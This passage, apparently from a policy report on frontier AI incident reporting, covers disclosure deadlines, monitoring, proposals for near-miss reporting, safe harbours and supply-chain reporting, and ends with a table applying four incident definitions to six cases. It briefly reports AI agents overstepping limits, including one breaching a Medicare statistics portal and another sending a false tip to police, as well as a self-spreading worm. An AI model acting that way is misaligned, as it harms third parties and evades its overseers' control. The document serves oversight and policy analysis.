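The task force said developers "must" disclose, but it is unclear what happens if they don't. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

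A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help when discovery is slow. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, so it could probably have met a 15-day deadline even though the tip was more than two months old. A reporting law therefore also needs rules on monitoring, because otherwise companies that look less carefully will have less to report.

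### Proposals for wider reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for rules on what data developers must preserve, and for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. An independent investigator could have asked the questions about OpenAI's safeguards that the outside researchers agreed not to ask. CSET proposed an independent investigation agency in 2024, before these incidents, along with a channel for reports from the public.

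A candid report can hurt the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and what engineers knew would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent a repeat. GovAI therefore suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early. The FAA's system gives pilots similar protection, but a pilot's honest slip is different from a company's decision to ignore warnings. It would be reasonable to protect the report itself while letting victims prove their case from other evidence.

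To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a brief notice first and the details after handling the emergency, and that they report less urgent events periodically. Officials could also accept anonymous, combined reports. In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 near misses might then send four quarterly summaries, so the regulator would have much less to read.

Reporting only by the largest developers would still miss many incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise New York's law for relying on the money and computing power used to train a model. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model may never learn how people use it, so Matias and Zhang want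 reports from the whole supply chain. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting it works in.

That comes closer to covering ordinary workplaces, where the setting often matters more than the size of the model. A small program that ranks job applicants can do more damage to people's careers than a frontier model that drafts emails. But that approach would also bring in thousands of employers and software firms with no safety staff, whose reports would be harder to check. For them, a duty to report actual harm to rights, as in the EU, seems more practical than a duty to report every near miss.

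### Six events under four definitions

The table below shows how the definitions apply to the Hugging Face breach and five earlier cases. The EU column shows only whether each event would qualify as a serious incident, assuming the Act's reporting duty covered the system involved.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday's hiring software, as alleged | Incident, if it discriminated | Incident, if editors accept that the software was implicated | Yes, if it broke equality law | No |
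| Robin Pocornie's interrupted exams | Doubtful, since the final ruling found no discrimination by the software | Only if the interruptions were more than an inconvenience | Probably not | No |
| Air Canada's advice on bereavement fares | Incident, if the chatbot was AI, because of the financial loss | Incident, if the chatbot was AI | No, the loss was too small | No |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing | Incident, if the cost to others or damage to reputation counts | Incident | Probably not | No |
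| The AWS outage involving Kiro | Doubtful, though the OECD's monitor lists it as an incident | Probably excluded as a routine outage | No, the disruption was neither serious nor irreversible | No |
| The Hugging Face breach | Incident, if the cost of the break-in counts as harm to property | Incident | Disputed | No, according to state officials |
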